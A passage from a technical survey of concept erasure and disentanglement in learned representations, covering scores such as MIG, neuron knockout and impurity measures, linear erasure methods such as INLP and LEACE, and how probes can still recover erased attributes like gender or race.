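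Locatello and colleagues prove that even an optimal predictor can be unfair on this scale when the target and the attribute are independent. For example, suppose that each is 1 half the time, and that the representation stores only one bit, which is 1 if the target, the attribute, or both are 1. The best guess is that the target equals the bit. People with the attribute then always receive a prediction of 1, and everyone else receives it half the time, for an unfairness of 0.25. If the representation had stored the target and the attribute in separate dimensions, the best classifier would have ignored the attribute and scored 0.

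In their experiments, higher disentanglement scores went with lower unfairness on every dataset, for every metric except Modularity. The correlation was strongest for DCI disentanglement, followed by MIG. More disentangled models also tended to predict more accurately, and accuracy was correlated with fairness, so accuracy may account for part of the relationship. The researchers warn that a different collection of models might not show the same correlations.

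These results support using disentanglement to make predictions fairer, but they provide little evidence about removal, because a later user could train another classifier to predict the attribute from the dimension that encodes it.

### Scoring what the remaining dimensions hold together

The simplest way to extend MIG to a group of dimensions would be to average the information that each one holds about the concept. But the average can be close to zero when the group as a whole determines the concept. For two dimensions, the chain rule gives

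$$I(x_1,x_2;C) = I(x_1;C) + I(x_2;C \mid x_1)$$

An average of single-dimension values omits the conditional term. In the xor code, both single-dimension values are 0, while the conditional term is one bit.

The problem also arises in more ordinary codes. Suppose that each of 101 dimensions matches a balanced concept 60% of the time, with independent errors. Each dimension then holds only 0.03 bits about the concept, so the average per dimension is also 0.03 bits. But a majority vote over all 101 is right about 98% of the time, so together they hold at least 0.85 bits. A linear probe can compute this vote, so even a simple subset test would detect the concept.

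Mahon and colleagues designed a score called neuron knockout to detect such joint storage. They match each factor to one dimension, then train one neural network on all the dimensions and another on all except the matched one. The score is the drop in accuracy:

$$\mathrm{NK}_i = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{all dimensions}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{all except the matched one})$$

The β-VAE model from the previous section, whose full code predicts the factors of 3D Shapes almost perfectly, lost an average of only 8 points of accuracy when predicting each factor from the remaining dimensions, so those dimensions were almost as informative as the whole code. A model called PartedVAE had the largest drop on that dataset, from 96%, but its accuracy was still about 36%.

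A check for removal should use the accuracy after deletion rather than the drop in accuracy. The drop is 0 both for a code that stores the concept in two perfect copies and for one that never contained it. Mahon and colleagues intend this, because neither code is disentangled with respect to the concept. But after the deletion, the concept can still be predicted from only the first code.

Two other scores come from work on concept bottleneck models. These models first predict properties that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use only those predictions to choose an answer, such as the species. An expert can correct a wrong property and see how the answer changes. Such corrections become unreliable if the number for wing colour also contains information about another property, such as beak shape. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust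 Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, call this extra information impurity.

Their oracle impurity score uses a small neural network for every pair of concepts, which predicts concept $j$ from the representation of concept $i$. They record its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example with the concept above a random example without it, so that 0.5 is chance. The resulting table of values is $\pi(\hat{c},c)$. They make a second table, $\pi(c,c)$, by predicting each concept from the true label of another, and combine the differences for $k$ concepts:

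$$\mathrm{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\big\lVert \pi(\hat{c},c) - \pi(c,c) \big\rVert_F$$

The double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The second table is a sensible baseline to subtract, because correlated concepts would partly predict each other even in a perfect model. But a serious leak can barely raise the score. For example, a commonly used bird dataset has 112 properties. If one property's representation fully revealed another, independent property, and everything else were perfect, the score would be about 0.009.

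The oracle score also examines one concept's representation at a time, so it misses information that several hold jointly. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore added the niche impurity score, which is a subset test. For each concept, the tester deletes every dimension whose correlation with the concept exceeds a threshold β, and measures how well a network predicts the concept from the rest. The score averages the AUC over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1:

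$$\mathrm{NIS} = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{AUC}_i(\beta)\, d\beta$$

By this definition, the tester masks some inputs of a network trained on the whole representation, instead of training a new network on the remaining dimensions. This can miss a leak, because a network trained on (C, A, A xor C) can predict C from the first dimension without learning the xor. It would then fail when the tester masked that dimension, although a new network trained on the other two would succeed. Neuron knockout avoids this by training a second network.

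Sun, Goldstein and Engelhard (2025), in *CLEAR*, score groups of dimensions with what they call the group mutual information gap. Their model puts "content", such as which digit an image shows, in one group and "style", such as the digit's colour, in another. Such a score can avoid the averaging problem if it estimates the information in each whole group at once. They used it to compare versions of their model, and it rose when they trained with both a term that rewards information about the content label in the first group and a penalty on that information in the second.

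The paper also proves that if the penalty equals $L$ on $N$ examples, the style dimensions hold at most $L + \log N$ of information about the content label. This bound is too loose to show that the penalty has removed anything, though the penalty may work well in practice. The penalty is never negative, and a label with ten values holds at most $\log 10$ of information, so with ten or more examples the bound allows the style dimensions to reveal the digit completely.

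### How far the impurity scores can be trusted

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested their scores on two hand-built codes for five correlated concepts. In the pure code, each dimension is a random number between 0.95 and 1 if its concept is present, and between 0 and 0.05 if not. In the impure code, the exact value within the range also encodes the other four concepts, so any single dimension determines all five.

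| Score | Pure code | Impure code |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle impurity | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| Niche impurity | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| MIG | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| SAP | 48.7% | 48.8% |
| DCI disentanglement | 99.99% | 99.50% |

The impurity scores clearly do better than the others. An exact MIG for the impure code would be 0, because every dimension is fully informative about every concept. The researchers attribute the error to how MIG estimates mutual information. Binning would explain it, because with 20 equal bins, all values from 0 to 0.05 fall into one bin and the extra information is lost.

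But the oracle score also missed most of the impurity. With the correlations used in this test, the true label of one concept predicts another with an AUC of about 0.58. A perfect probe on the impure code would reach 1.0 for every pair, which would make the oracle score about 75%. The reported score of 22.6% corresponds to a typical AUC of only about 0.71. The probes, small networks with 32 hidden units, evidently failed to learn most of the fine pattern within each range.

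Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues checked whether the size of the probe matters, using models trained on dSprites. The oracle score hardly changed once the probes had at least 32 hidden units, and they concluded that testers need not tune the probes. But probes of that size missed most of the information in the hand-built code.

The scores can also be too high. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) reports them for "hard" bottleneck models. These models learn the concepts separately from the final task and pass on only a 0 or 1 for each, so the paper treats them as free of leakage. The oracle score was still above zero on every dataset, and similar to its values for models with substantial leakage. It also varied widely between repeated measurements of the same model, because each measurement trains new networks. The niche score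 was high for all the hard models, and when two models were compared, it tended to be lower for the one with more leakage.

Some of this follows from the definitions. The oracle score counts deviations in both directions, so a model can get a positive score just by predicting its concepts badly. The niche score has no baseline for correlated concepts, which is probably the main reason even the pure code scored 66%. When the threshold is higher than the concept's correlation with its own dimension, the tester deletes nothing, so the AUC rises for every code that contains the concept.

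Parisini and colleagues propose replacing the scores with differences in mutual information. One of their measures captures how much more information each learned concept carries about the task than the true concept does. Across eight datasets, its correlation with the damage leakage does when experts correct a model's concepts ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for the oracle score. But their measure of leakage between concepts compares two learned concepts at a time, so it would miss the joint information that the niche score was meant to capture. They describe this joint information as generally a lesser effect. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses both impurity scores and treats a niche score of 0.5 as indicating no impurity.

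### The choice of split and probe

A subset test evaluates one particular split of the dimensions. If a tester assigns almost every dimension to the concept, the remaining dimensions will pass, but like a constant vector, they will be useless for anything else.

Methods that are sensible for measuring disentanglement can choose the wrong dimensions to delete when testing removal. Mahon and colleagues require every factor to have its own dimension. In one model trained on 3D Shapes, the same dimension had the most information about both size and colour, so they matched it to colour and gave size another one. The knockout test for size would then leave in place the dimension with the most information about size. If the tester chose dimensions by correlation, as the niche score does, they would delete neither dimension of (A, A xor C), because neither is correlated with C, even though deleting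 one would be enough to remove C.

The result also depends on the data used. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) compared models that differed in how much their concept predictions relied on parts of the input unrelated to the concept. Both impurity scores indicated no impurity in any of the models. According to the paper, this is because the scores compare predictions with labels on unaltered data, whereas its own tests alter the input and check whether the predictions change.

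Even with a suitable split and suitable data, the result depends on the probe. In a study published in April 2025, editing the latent representations of chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset lowered the AUC of a probe for the patient's race from 0.89 to 0.52. That is close to chance, but only for this probe. *FairSplit* (2026) tested frozen features from CLIP, OpenAI's image encoder. Linear probes recovered the sensitive attribute from the "fair" part of the representation with an accuracy of only 50–64%, but a two-layer network recovered it in every setting.

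## What does a linear erasure guarantee cover?

Some erasure methods come with a proof of linear guardedness, so testers don't have to train every possible linear probe. However, the proof limits how low a probe's loss can go, but not how accurate the probe can be, and it holds exactly only on the data used to fit the eraser.

We can compare the methods with a small example. In a sample of half women and half men, 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. The representation has two dimensions, one for profession (1 for nurses, 0 for surgeons) and one for gender (1 for women, 0 for men).

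### Deleting directions one at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which works in rounds. In each round the engineer trains a linear classifier to predict the concept and takes its weight vector $w$. The engineer then subtracts from every representation its component along $w$:

$$x \;\mapsto\; x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

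After the engineer deletes the classifier's direction from the vectors, the classifier gives every input the same score. The engineer then trains a new classifier on the resulting vectors, deletes its direction too, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class. For a two-valued concept, each round removes one dimension.

In the example, the first classifier uses only the gender dimension, so the first round deletes it. Profession still predicts gender with 80% accuracy, so the second round deletes profession and leaves nothing.

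Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues ran 35 rounds of linear erasure on GloVe, an older collection of word vectors, using the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. They had labelled the words by their position along the direction from "she" to "he", so a linear classifier started with 100% accuracy. After erasure, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered the labels with 85.0% accuracy.

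They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions in these vectors. Linear guardedness requires removing far fewer. According to *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single projection along the difference between the two class averages guards about as well as the 35 rounds and disturbs the neighbourhoods of other words less, though INLP scored better on WEAT, a test for stereotyped associations between groups of words. INLP needs many rounds because a classifier's weights depend on the noise in the data as well as on the class averages, so deleting $w$ usually leaves part of the difference between the averages for later rounds to remove. In the example, the averages differ by (0.6, 1), and the first round removes only the second component.

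R-LACE, the method behind the BERT experiment in the first section, searches for the whole projection at once. It sets up a game in which a linear predictor tries to recover the concept while a projection matrix $P$ tries to prevent it:

$$\max_{P}\;\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta \cdot PX,\, Z)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the predictor's weight vector and $L$ is its loss. The training usually works well, but its success is an empirical finding.

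### Equal averages and the LEACE map

Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* that linear guardedness is equivalent to a condition anyone can check with simple arithmetic. The following statements are either all true or all false:

- For every convex loss, no linear predictor of $Z$ from $X$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.
- The average of $X$ is the same for every value of $Z$.
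- Every coordinate of $X$ has zero covariance with $Z$.

A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several scores is never higher than the average of the losses at those scores. Log loss and squared error are convex, but the error rate isn't, because it depends only on whether each answer is right.

The proof that equal averages imply guardedness takes one line. Let the predictor's score be $AX + b$, with weights $A$ and a constant $b$. Then

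$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(AX+b,\,Z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(A\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z]+b,\,Z)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(A\,\mathbb{E}[X]+b,\,Z)\big]$$

The inequality follows from convexity, because replacing every vector by its class average cannot raise the loss. The equality holds because the class averages are the same. The last expression is the loss of a constant guess, so the predictor does no better by using $X$.

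The converse is easiest to see for a two-valued concept and logistic regression. At the best constant prediction, which is the base rate for every example, the gradient of the log loss with respect to the weights is $-\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)$. If any coordinate has a non-zero covariance with the concept, giving that coordinate a small weight of the same sign lowers the loss, so the vectors were not guarded.

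To erase a concept from linear probes, then, an engineer only has to make the covariance zero. Many maps do this, including one that sends every input to the same vector. LEACE is the one that changes the representation least:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,P\,W\,\big(x - \mathbb{E}[X]\big)$$

$W$ is the whitening matrix $(\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$, where $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the representation and the superscript + denotes the pseudoinverse, which equals the inverse when one exists. Multiplying by $W$ gives the data equal variance in every direction and removes correlations. $\Sigma_{XZ}$ contains the covariances between the representation and the concept. $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, which are the whitened directions that correlate with the concept. After applying $P$, the formula undoes the whitening with $W^{+}$ and subtracts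 the result from $x$.

For a two-valued concept the map has a simpler form. Let $m$ be the difference between the class averages and $\Sigma$ stand for $\Sigma_{XX}$, assumed invertible. Then

$$r(x) = x - u(x)\,m, \qquad u(x) = \frac{m^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mathbb{E}[X])}{m^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}m}$$

The number $u(x)$ is the best linear estimate of the concept, scaled so that its average differs by 1 between the classes. LEACE moves each vector along $m$ by $u(x)$, which cancels the difference between the classes' average vectors.

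This form also shows why the change is minimal. Along any direction in the space, the eraser must cancel the difference between the class averages by subtracting a linear function of $x$. Of all linear functions with the required difference, a multiple of $u(x)$ has the smallest variance, because $u$ separates the classes with the least noise. The same $u$ is best for every direction, so one map minimises the mean squared change however the directions are weighted. Belrose and colleagues prove this for every norm that comes from an inner product.

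In the example, a linear function predicts gender exactly, so $u(x)$ is ½ for women and −½ for men. LEACE sets the gender dimension to ½ for everyone. It also lowers the profession dimension by 0.3 for women and raises it by 0.3 for men. The table shows the new profession dimension minus a constant 0.3.

| Group | Share of their gender | Before (profession, gender) | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women nurses | 80% | (1, 1) | 0.4 |
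| Women surgeons | 20% | (0, 1) | −0.6 |
| Men nurses | 20% | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Men surgeons | 80% | (0, 0) | 0 |

Women and men now both average 0.2. The mean squared change is 0.34, compared with 0.38 for an orthogonal projection along $m$ and 0.50 for replacing both dimensions with their averages. The four groups still have four different values, so the erased vector still determines everyone's gender. No linear probe can use the erased vector to lower its convex loss, but a probe that can treat separate ranges of values differently recovers gender without error.

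### Guarded loss and unguarded accuracy

Classes with equal averages can differ in spread by any amount. Suppose a representation has one dimension and the concept has two equally common classes. Class 0 is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and class 1 with mean 0 and variance 9. The averages are already equal, so LEACE leaves the representation unchanged.

Logistic regression gets 50% accuracy. With unlimited data, its best weight is exactly zero. On a large balanced sample, its boundary falls close to the overall average of 0, which has half of each class on either side.

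A single threshold can do better. If the tester predicts class 1 whenever $x$ exceeds $t$, the accuracy is

$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi(t) + 1 - \Phi(t/3)\big]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The best threshold is about 1.57. It classifies 94% of class 0 correctly and 30% of class 1, for an accuracy of 62%. This is still a linear classifier, applied to data that satisfies the guarantee perfectly.

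The threshold doesn't contradict the theorem, because it does well on accuracy but badly on every convex loss. If the classes are labeled −1 and +1 and have equal averages and equal sizes, any linear score $s$ has an expected squared error of $1 + \mathbb{E}[s^2]$, which is lowest when $s$ is always 0. The members of class 1 that lie far below the threshold produce large errors that outweigh the gains elsewhere.

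A threshold on $|x|$, again with the cutoff at 1.57, reaches 74%, and no predictor can do better. The guarantee doesn't cover this threshold rule because it isn't linear in $x$. A logistic regression that also receives $x^2$ as an input would find it.

The gap between loss and accuracy can be much wider. Suppose class 0 always has the value 0, and class 1 has the value −1 in 99% of cases and 99 in the remaining 1%. Both averages are 0, so the data is linearly guarded, yet a threshold at −0.5 is right 99.5% of the time. Any linear score that separates the other points incurs a large loss on the rare outliers, which cancels the gain. A linear probe trained to minimise log loss can therefore be at chance on data where another linear classifier is almost perfect, so a report of "linear probe at chance" depends on how the tester trained the probe.

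Ravfogel and colleagues illustrate the same gap with a predictor that always gives the correct answer a probability only slightly above one half. Its accuracy is perfect, but its log loss is close to that of guessing. The example works only if the predictor family limits how far probabilities can be from one half. If the family allows any linear weights, multiplying this predictor's weights by a large number would bring its loss close to zero, so the data would not be guarded.

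### What a later classifier can pass on

In practice, an engineer trains a classifier for some other task on the erased vectors, and people see only its labels. For classifiers with two labels, Ravfogel and colleagues prove a result about a restricted family of linear predictors, each of which gives a fixed probability δ, such as 0.75, to the answer it favours and 1 − δ to the other. If the vectors contain less than ε of V-information about the concept for this family, so do the labels produced by any two-label linear classifier applied to them. This holds because any prediction that a member of the family makes from such a label could also be made by another member directly from the vector.

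LEACE does not supply what this theorem requires. For a balanced concept, the V-information in the restricted family is

$$\Big(a - \tfrac12\Big)\log_2\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

where $a$ is the best accuracy that any linear classifier achieves. The condition is really about accuracy. In the unequal-spread example, ordinary linear V-information is zero, but with δ = 0.75 this formula gives 0.19 bits. If a classifier for some unrelated task happened to place its boundary at 1.57, it would give a positive label to 30% of class 1 and 6% of class 0.

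A second result states the condition in terms of accuracy. If the concept is balanced and no linear classifier beats guessing by more than ε, the share of positive labels any linear classifier assigns differs between the two groups by at most 2ε. The unequal-spread example reaches this limit, with ε = 0.12 and a difference of 0.24.

To test the two-label case, the researchers trained classifiers on the erased BERT vectors to tell apart the professions in each of 15 pairs. The classifiers' labels revealed much less about gender than the original vectors did. When the researchers deliberately trained two-label classifiers to reveal gender, the leak was larger but still below the original level. They attribute this leak to imperfect generalisation by R-LACE.

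The protection fails with more than two labels. A linear layer's scores are linear in the guarded vector, but the predicted label is the one with the highest score, and choosing the highest is not a linear operation. Earlier work wrongly assumed that such a layer, like the one a language model uses to choose its next word, could not recover the concept because it is linear. In the four-quadrant example from the first section, the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) are enough to produce the four labels that reveal gender.

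Ravfogel and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose linear boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of the concept. Then some multiclass linear classifier produces labels from which a linear probe recovers the concept almost completely. This explains why four to eight labels were enough to leak gender from BERT's guarded vectors. Two linear classifiers, with the first choosing a label that the second takes as input, form a small neural network whose hidden units are the labels.

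### Rounding error and new data

The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic and covers one dataset. In *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure*, Sharma and Khattar (2026) measured what happens without these assumptions. They applied LEACE to features from ResNet-18, an image classifier, and then tried to recover which of two kinds of object a picture showed.

After the erasure, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent was right about 51% of the time, which suggested that the erasure had worked. A ridge regression, which is also linear but finds its weights by solving an equation, reached 83–96% on the same features. It reached this accuracy only when both the erasure and the regression ran in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. In double precision, its accuracy fell to about 51%.

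Sharma and Khattar attribute the difference to rounding. In single precision, the eraser leaves a faint but consistent trace of the concept in a direction with almost no variance. Solving for the probe in closed form can give that direction an enormous weight and make the trace readable, whereas gradient descent reaches such weights slowly, if at all. Three coarser number formats also gave about 51%, apparently because their rounding errors scramble the trace. They changed the precision of the eraser and the probe together, so the experiment does not show which matters. They recommend fitting the eraser in double precision and checking it with a probe solved in closed form.

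Double precision does not help with new data. Linear accuracy was still 58.5–59.8% on images not used to fit the eraser. LEACE equalises the sample averages, which differ from the population averages by sampling error. He et al. show that, if the representation strongly encoded the concept to begin with, the squared size of the leftover difference grows in proportion to $d/n$ and hardly depends on how strong that encoding was. Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ is the number of examples used to fit the eraser.

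A rough calculation turns this into an accuracy. For a balanced concept whose classes are normally distributed with equal spread, a linear classifier that knew the leftover direction would be right with probability of about

$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{d/n}\,\big)$$

Sharma and Khattar's main experiments fitted each eraser on 4,000 examples in 512 dimensions, which gives 64%. An attacker who had to learn the direction from another 4,000 examples would reach about 60%, close to the measured values. Sampling error alone could therefore explain the leak. Lowering the 64% to 51% would require fitting each eraser on about 800,000 examples.

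He and colleagues found the same pattern with more data. They applied LEACE to vectors from four image encoders for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling. Averaged over 85 pairs of attributes, linear probes had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and 0.538–0.554 on photographs of other people. Small neural networks reached 0.863–0.903 on those photographs. The linear information left by sampling error is therefore small compared with the nonlinear information, which the guarantee does not cover by design.

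### Leakage among people with the same task label

In the nurse example, a linear probe that is also given a person's profession can recover gender from the erased vector. The value after erasure is profession minus 0.6 times gender, so subtracting the known profession leaves only the gender term. Among nurses, the value is 0.4 for women and 1 for men. LEACE makes the averages for men and women equal across the whole sample by making them differ within each profession.

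Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues warned in 2020 that a dataset can be guarded for gender overall while a classifier can still recover gender among nurses. To address this, they trained each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession.

He and colleagues prove that the conflict is unavoidable. Let $Y$ be a task label with the values 0 and 1, and let $q$ be the share of examples with $Y = 1$. Let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ be the average vectors for the two labels, $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ the rates of the concept among them, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ the covariances between vector and concept within each label. Then

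$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z) = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

Linear guardedness makes the left side zero. If the concept is more common under one label than the other, and the average vector still differs between the labels, the last term is not zero. Then $c_0$ or $c_1$ must be non-zero to cancel it, so a linear probe can predict the concept within at least one label. For such a concept, an eraser cannot achieve linear guardedness both overall and within each label while keeping the linear signal for the task.

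A stronger eraser cannot prevent this leak if the concept and the task label are associated and the representation is still informative about the label. He et al. show that, under these conditions, even a representation completely independent of the concept must reveal something about it once the label is known. If the concept and label are not associated, LEACE can still leave a leak among examples with the same label, because it removes only one direction while $c_0$ and $c_1$ may point in two different directions.

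The chest X-ray experiment from the first section shows the size of the effect. The researchers erased information about whether a patient had a chest tube. About 88% of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. Predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone therefore gives an AUC of 0.886.

After LEACE, the best attacker still had an AUC of 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, down from 0.870 before erasure, while logistic regression had 0.606. The erased vectors therefore still contain information beyond the diagnosis. An auditor would miss this by comparing 0.804, the result for an attacker with the erased vectors alone, with 0.886.

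Part of that 0.606 is sampling error, since the attack was on new patients. To isolate the rest, the researchers fitted LEACE on the same vectors they then attacked. Logistic regression still reached 0.564 in one diagnosis group and 0.530 in the other. The theorem predicts this kind of leak even when the eraser is fitted on all the data.

Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages within each diagnosis and lets the overall averages differ. The same test then gave 0.502 and 0.483. On new patients, TC-LEACE was no better than LEACE at stopping the best attacker, which reached an AUC of 0.767 within diagnoses, but it preserved more of the task. A linear probe for collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.907 on the original vectors, 0.865 after TC-LEACE and 0.731 after LEACE. An audit that ignored the diagnosis would wrongly rank TC-LEACE below LEACE, because an attacker without the diagnosis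 reached 0.857 after TC-LEACE.

The conflict remains even when the eraser protects the task signal. SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, makes the covariance with the concept zero while leaving the covariance with the task label unchanged, so by the formula above it must leak within labels whenever the concept and the label are associated. For a two-valued concept it also deletes the same direction as LEACE, and He and colleagues note that unregularised linear models retrained on either output make identical predictions. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, compared SPLINCE and LEACE on four datasets. Accuracy for the worst-served group was the same to two decimal places on three of them and differed by half a point on the fourth. Their main comparison admits only erasers whose linear leakage over the whole dataset is below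 10%. An eraser can pass that test and still leak more within each task label, and the theorem gives reason to expect some leakage within labels from an eraser that keeps the task signal.

Some defences add new information about the concept. One method proposed for medical images uses each patient's concept label to subtract the difference between the group averages. Suppose a representation contains only profession, so gender cannot be predicted from it among nurses, and women average 0.8 while men average 0.2. Subtracting 0.6 from every woman's value makes the averages equal, but it produces the four values in the table, which identify gender. On the chest X-rays, this method raised the AUC of a neural-network attacker within diagnoses by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with no erasure.

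## Do nonlinear erasure methods survive a change of probe?

Neural networks can still recover a concept after LEACE has hidden it from linear probes, so researchers have developed methods meant to stop nonlinear probes too. But no simple condition like equal averages guards against all neural networks, so developers usually support a nonlinear method by showing that some probes trained on the erased vectors fail. A different probe may still recover the concept, as has happened with several of these methods.

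### An adversary at chance and a fresh classifier

An early approach was adversarial training. The engineer trains three networks together: an encoder $h$ that turns a text into a vector, a classifier $c$ that predicts the task label $y$ from the vector, and an adversary $a$ that tries to predict the concept $z$. With $L$ as the log loss, the training goals are

$$\min_{a}\; L\big(a(h(x)),z\big), \qquad \min_{h,\,c}\; L\big(c(h(x)),y\big) - L\big(a(h(x)),z\big)$$

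The adversary learns to predict the concept, while the encoder learns to improve the classifier's accuracy and reduce the adversary's. Even if the adversary ends up at chance, the concept may not be gone.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this conclusion on tweets. The tasks were to predict a tweet's sentiment and whether it mentioned another user. The concepts were the writer's race (inferred from location and wording, so really dialect), gender and age. They balanced the data so that guessing scored 50% on every task and concept. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier to predict the concept, using the same architecture as the adversary and the same tweets.

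The adversary's own accuracy was around 50% in every case, but the fresh classifier did better:

| Task and concept | Fresh classifier, no adversarial training | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
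| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed some information about race but very little about gender. Overfitting was not the reason information remained, because newly trained classifiers also beat chance on the tweets used to train the encoder, with accuracies of 58.1–64.3%. On 166,000 new tweets, accuracy for race in the sentiment task was 59.7%, higher than the 56.0% in the table.

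The adversary's accuracy measures how well one set of weights predicts the concept while the encoder keeps changing. Whether the concept can be recovered depends on the best weights for the final encoder, which training may not find. The encoder's loss is also lowest when the adversary is confidently wrong, not when the vector is uninformative. Suppose the encoder stores race as +1 or −1 in one dimension. Once the adversary has learned which sign means which, the encoder can lower its loss by swapping the signs. The adversary is then always wrong until it relearns, and the encoder can swap again. The adversary might average 50% over training even though a fresh classifier would be right every time.

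This may be only part of the explanation. Elazar and Goldberg call the gap surprising and do not identify its cause. They tried restarting the adversary from new random weights every few rounds. This should have helped if the old weights were the problem, but it worked no better than their other attempts.

A stronger adversary did not reliably help either. For race in the sentiment task, none of the adversaries with 500 to 8,000 hidden units did better than the original one with 300. With a 5,000-unit adversary for age, the fresh classifier still predicted age with 60.2% accuracy, slightly higher than with no adversary. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the classifier's accuracy on race to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the task. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that researchers should check an adversary's score with a separately trained classifier, preferably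 on new data.

### Kernels before the erasure

Kernelized erasure avoids training a neural adversary. A kernel measures the similarity of two vectors, which is equivalent to computing a list of features from each vector and comparing the lists. The features can include squares and products, and there can be infinitely many of them. Kernelized Concept Erasure, which is a kernel version of R-LACE, and kSAL both apply linear erasure to these features instead of to the original vectors.

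According to *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026), these methods protect only against linear probes of the chosen features. A probe can still exploit nonlinear patterns in those features, so the protection may not transfer to another kernel or a neural network.

For example, suppose a representation has one dimension. Women's biographies have the value −1 or 1, equally often. Men's have the value 0 half the time, and −√2 or √2 a quarter of the time each. In both groups, the values average 0 and their squares average 1. If the kernel's features are $x$ and $x^2$, linear guardedness already holds, and an eraser such as LEACE would leave these features unchanged. But the value still determines the person's gender. A linear probe that receives $x^4$ beats guessing, because $x^4$ averages 1 for women and 2 for men, and a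 small neural network can classify all five values correctly.

Adding more features does not solve the problem if the method outputs the edited features themselves, because a nonlinear probe can still detect differences when the averages are equal. Akbari and colleagues note that the method would guarantee full independence only if the features were approximately normally distributed.

### Matching whole distributions

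Three newer methods apply the kernel after the erasure instead. They compare the erased vectors of the groups and try to make the two distributions the same, which is removal in the strictest sense. A common measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. If $x$ and $x'$ are random erased vectors from group $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ from group $Q$, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y), \qquad k(x,y) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

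The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the last is the similarity between groups. With this Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), searches for an orthogonal projection that keeps $r$ dimensions and deletes the rest. It writes the projection as $UU^{\top}$ and directly minimises the MMD, plus a penalty that keeps the columns of $U$ perpendicular and of unit length. The engineer chooses $r$, and smaller values remove more of the concept and more of everything else. A "cascaded" version applies a form of LEACE first, because the MMD penalty alone left strong linear traces of the concept.

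Obliviator and the method of Simai and colleagues use HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which sums the squared covariances between the features of the vector and those of the concept. For a two-valued concept, HSIC is the squared MMD multiplied by a constant that depends on the base rate and how the labels are coded. All three methods are therefore designed to reduce essentially the same quantity. They differ in the changes they allow and in how they preserve other information.

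In each round, Obliviator trains a small network with a loss that penalizes a high HSIC between the network's output and the concept. The loss also rewards a high HSIC between the output and the original vector, the previous round's vector and, if available, the task label. Obliviator then computes functions of the output that have zero covariance with the concept and covary most strongly with the information to be kept, and uses them as input to the next round. Akbari and colleagues also trained a single network with the same loss, but it never fully erased the concept.

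Simai and colleagues train an autoencoder. The encoder compresses the vector $X$ to a code $Z$ of 512 numbers, and the decoder reconstructs $X$ from $Z$ and the concept $C$. Because the decoder receives the concept separately, the code does not need to contain it. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between $Z$ and $C$. The reason for using reconstruction is an identity that holds whenever $Z$ is computed from $X$ and is independent of $C$:

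$$I(X;Z) = H(X \mid C) - H(X \mid Z,C)$$

Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero, and no other code that is independent of the concept can then hold more information about $X$.

One of the theorem's assumptions is that the code is independent of the concept, so the theorem proves that the code keeps everything else, not that training removes the concept. Simai and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee of perfect nonlinear guardedness, but they acknowledge that training may not reach the ideal conditions.

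### Why a penalty near zero is not independence

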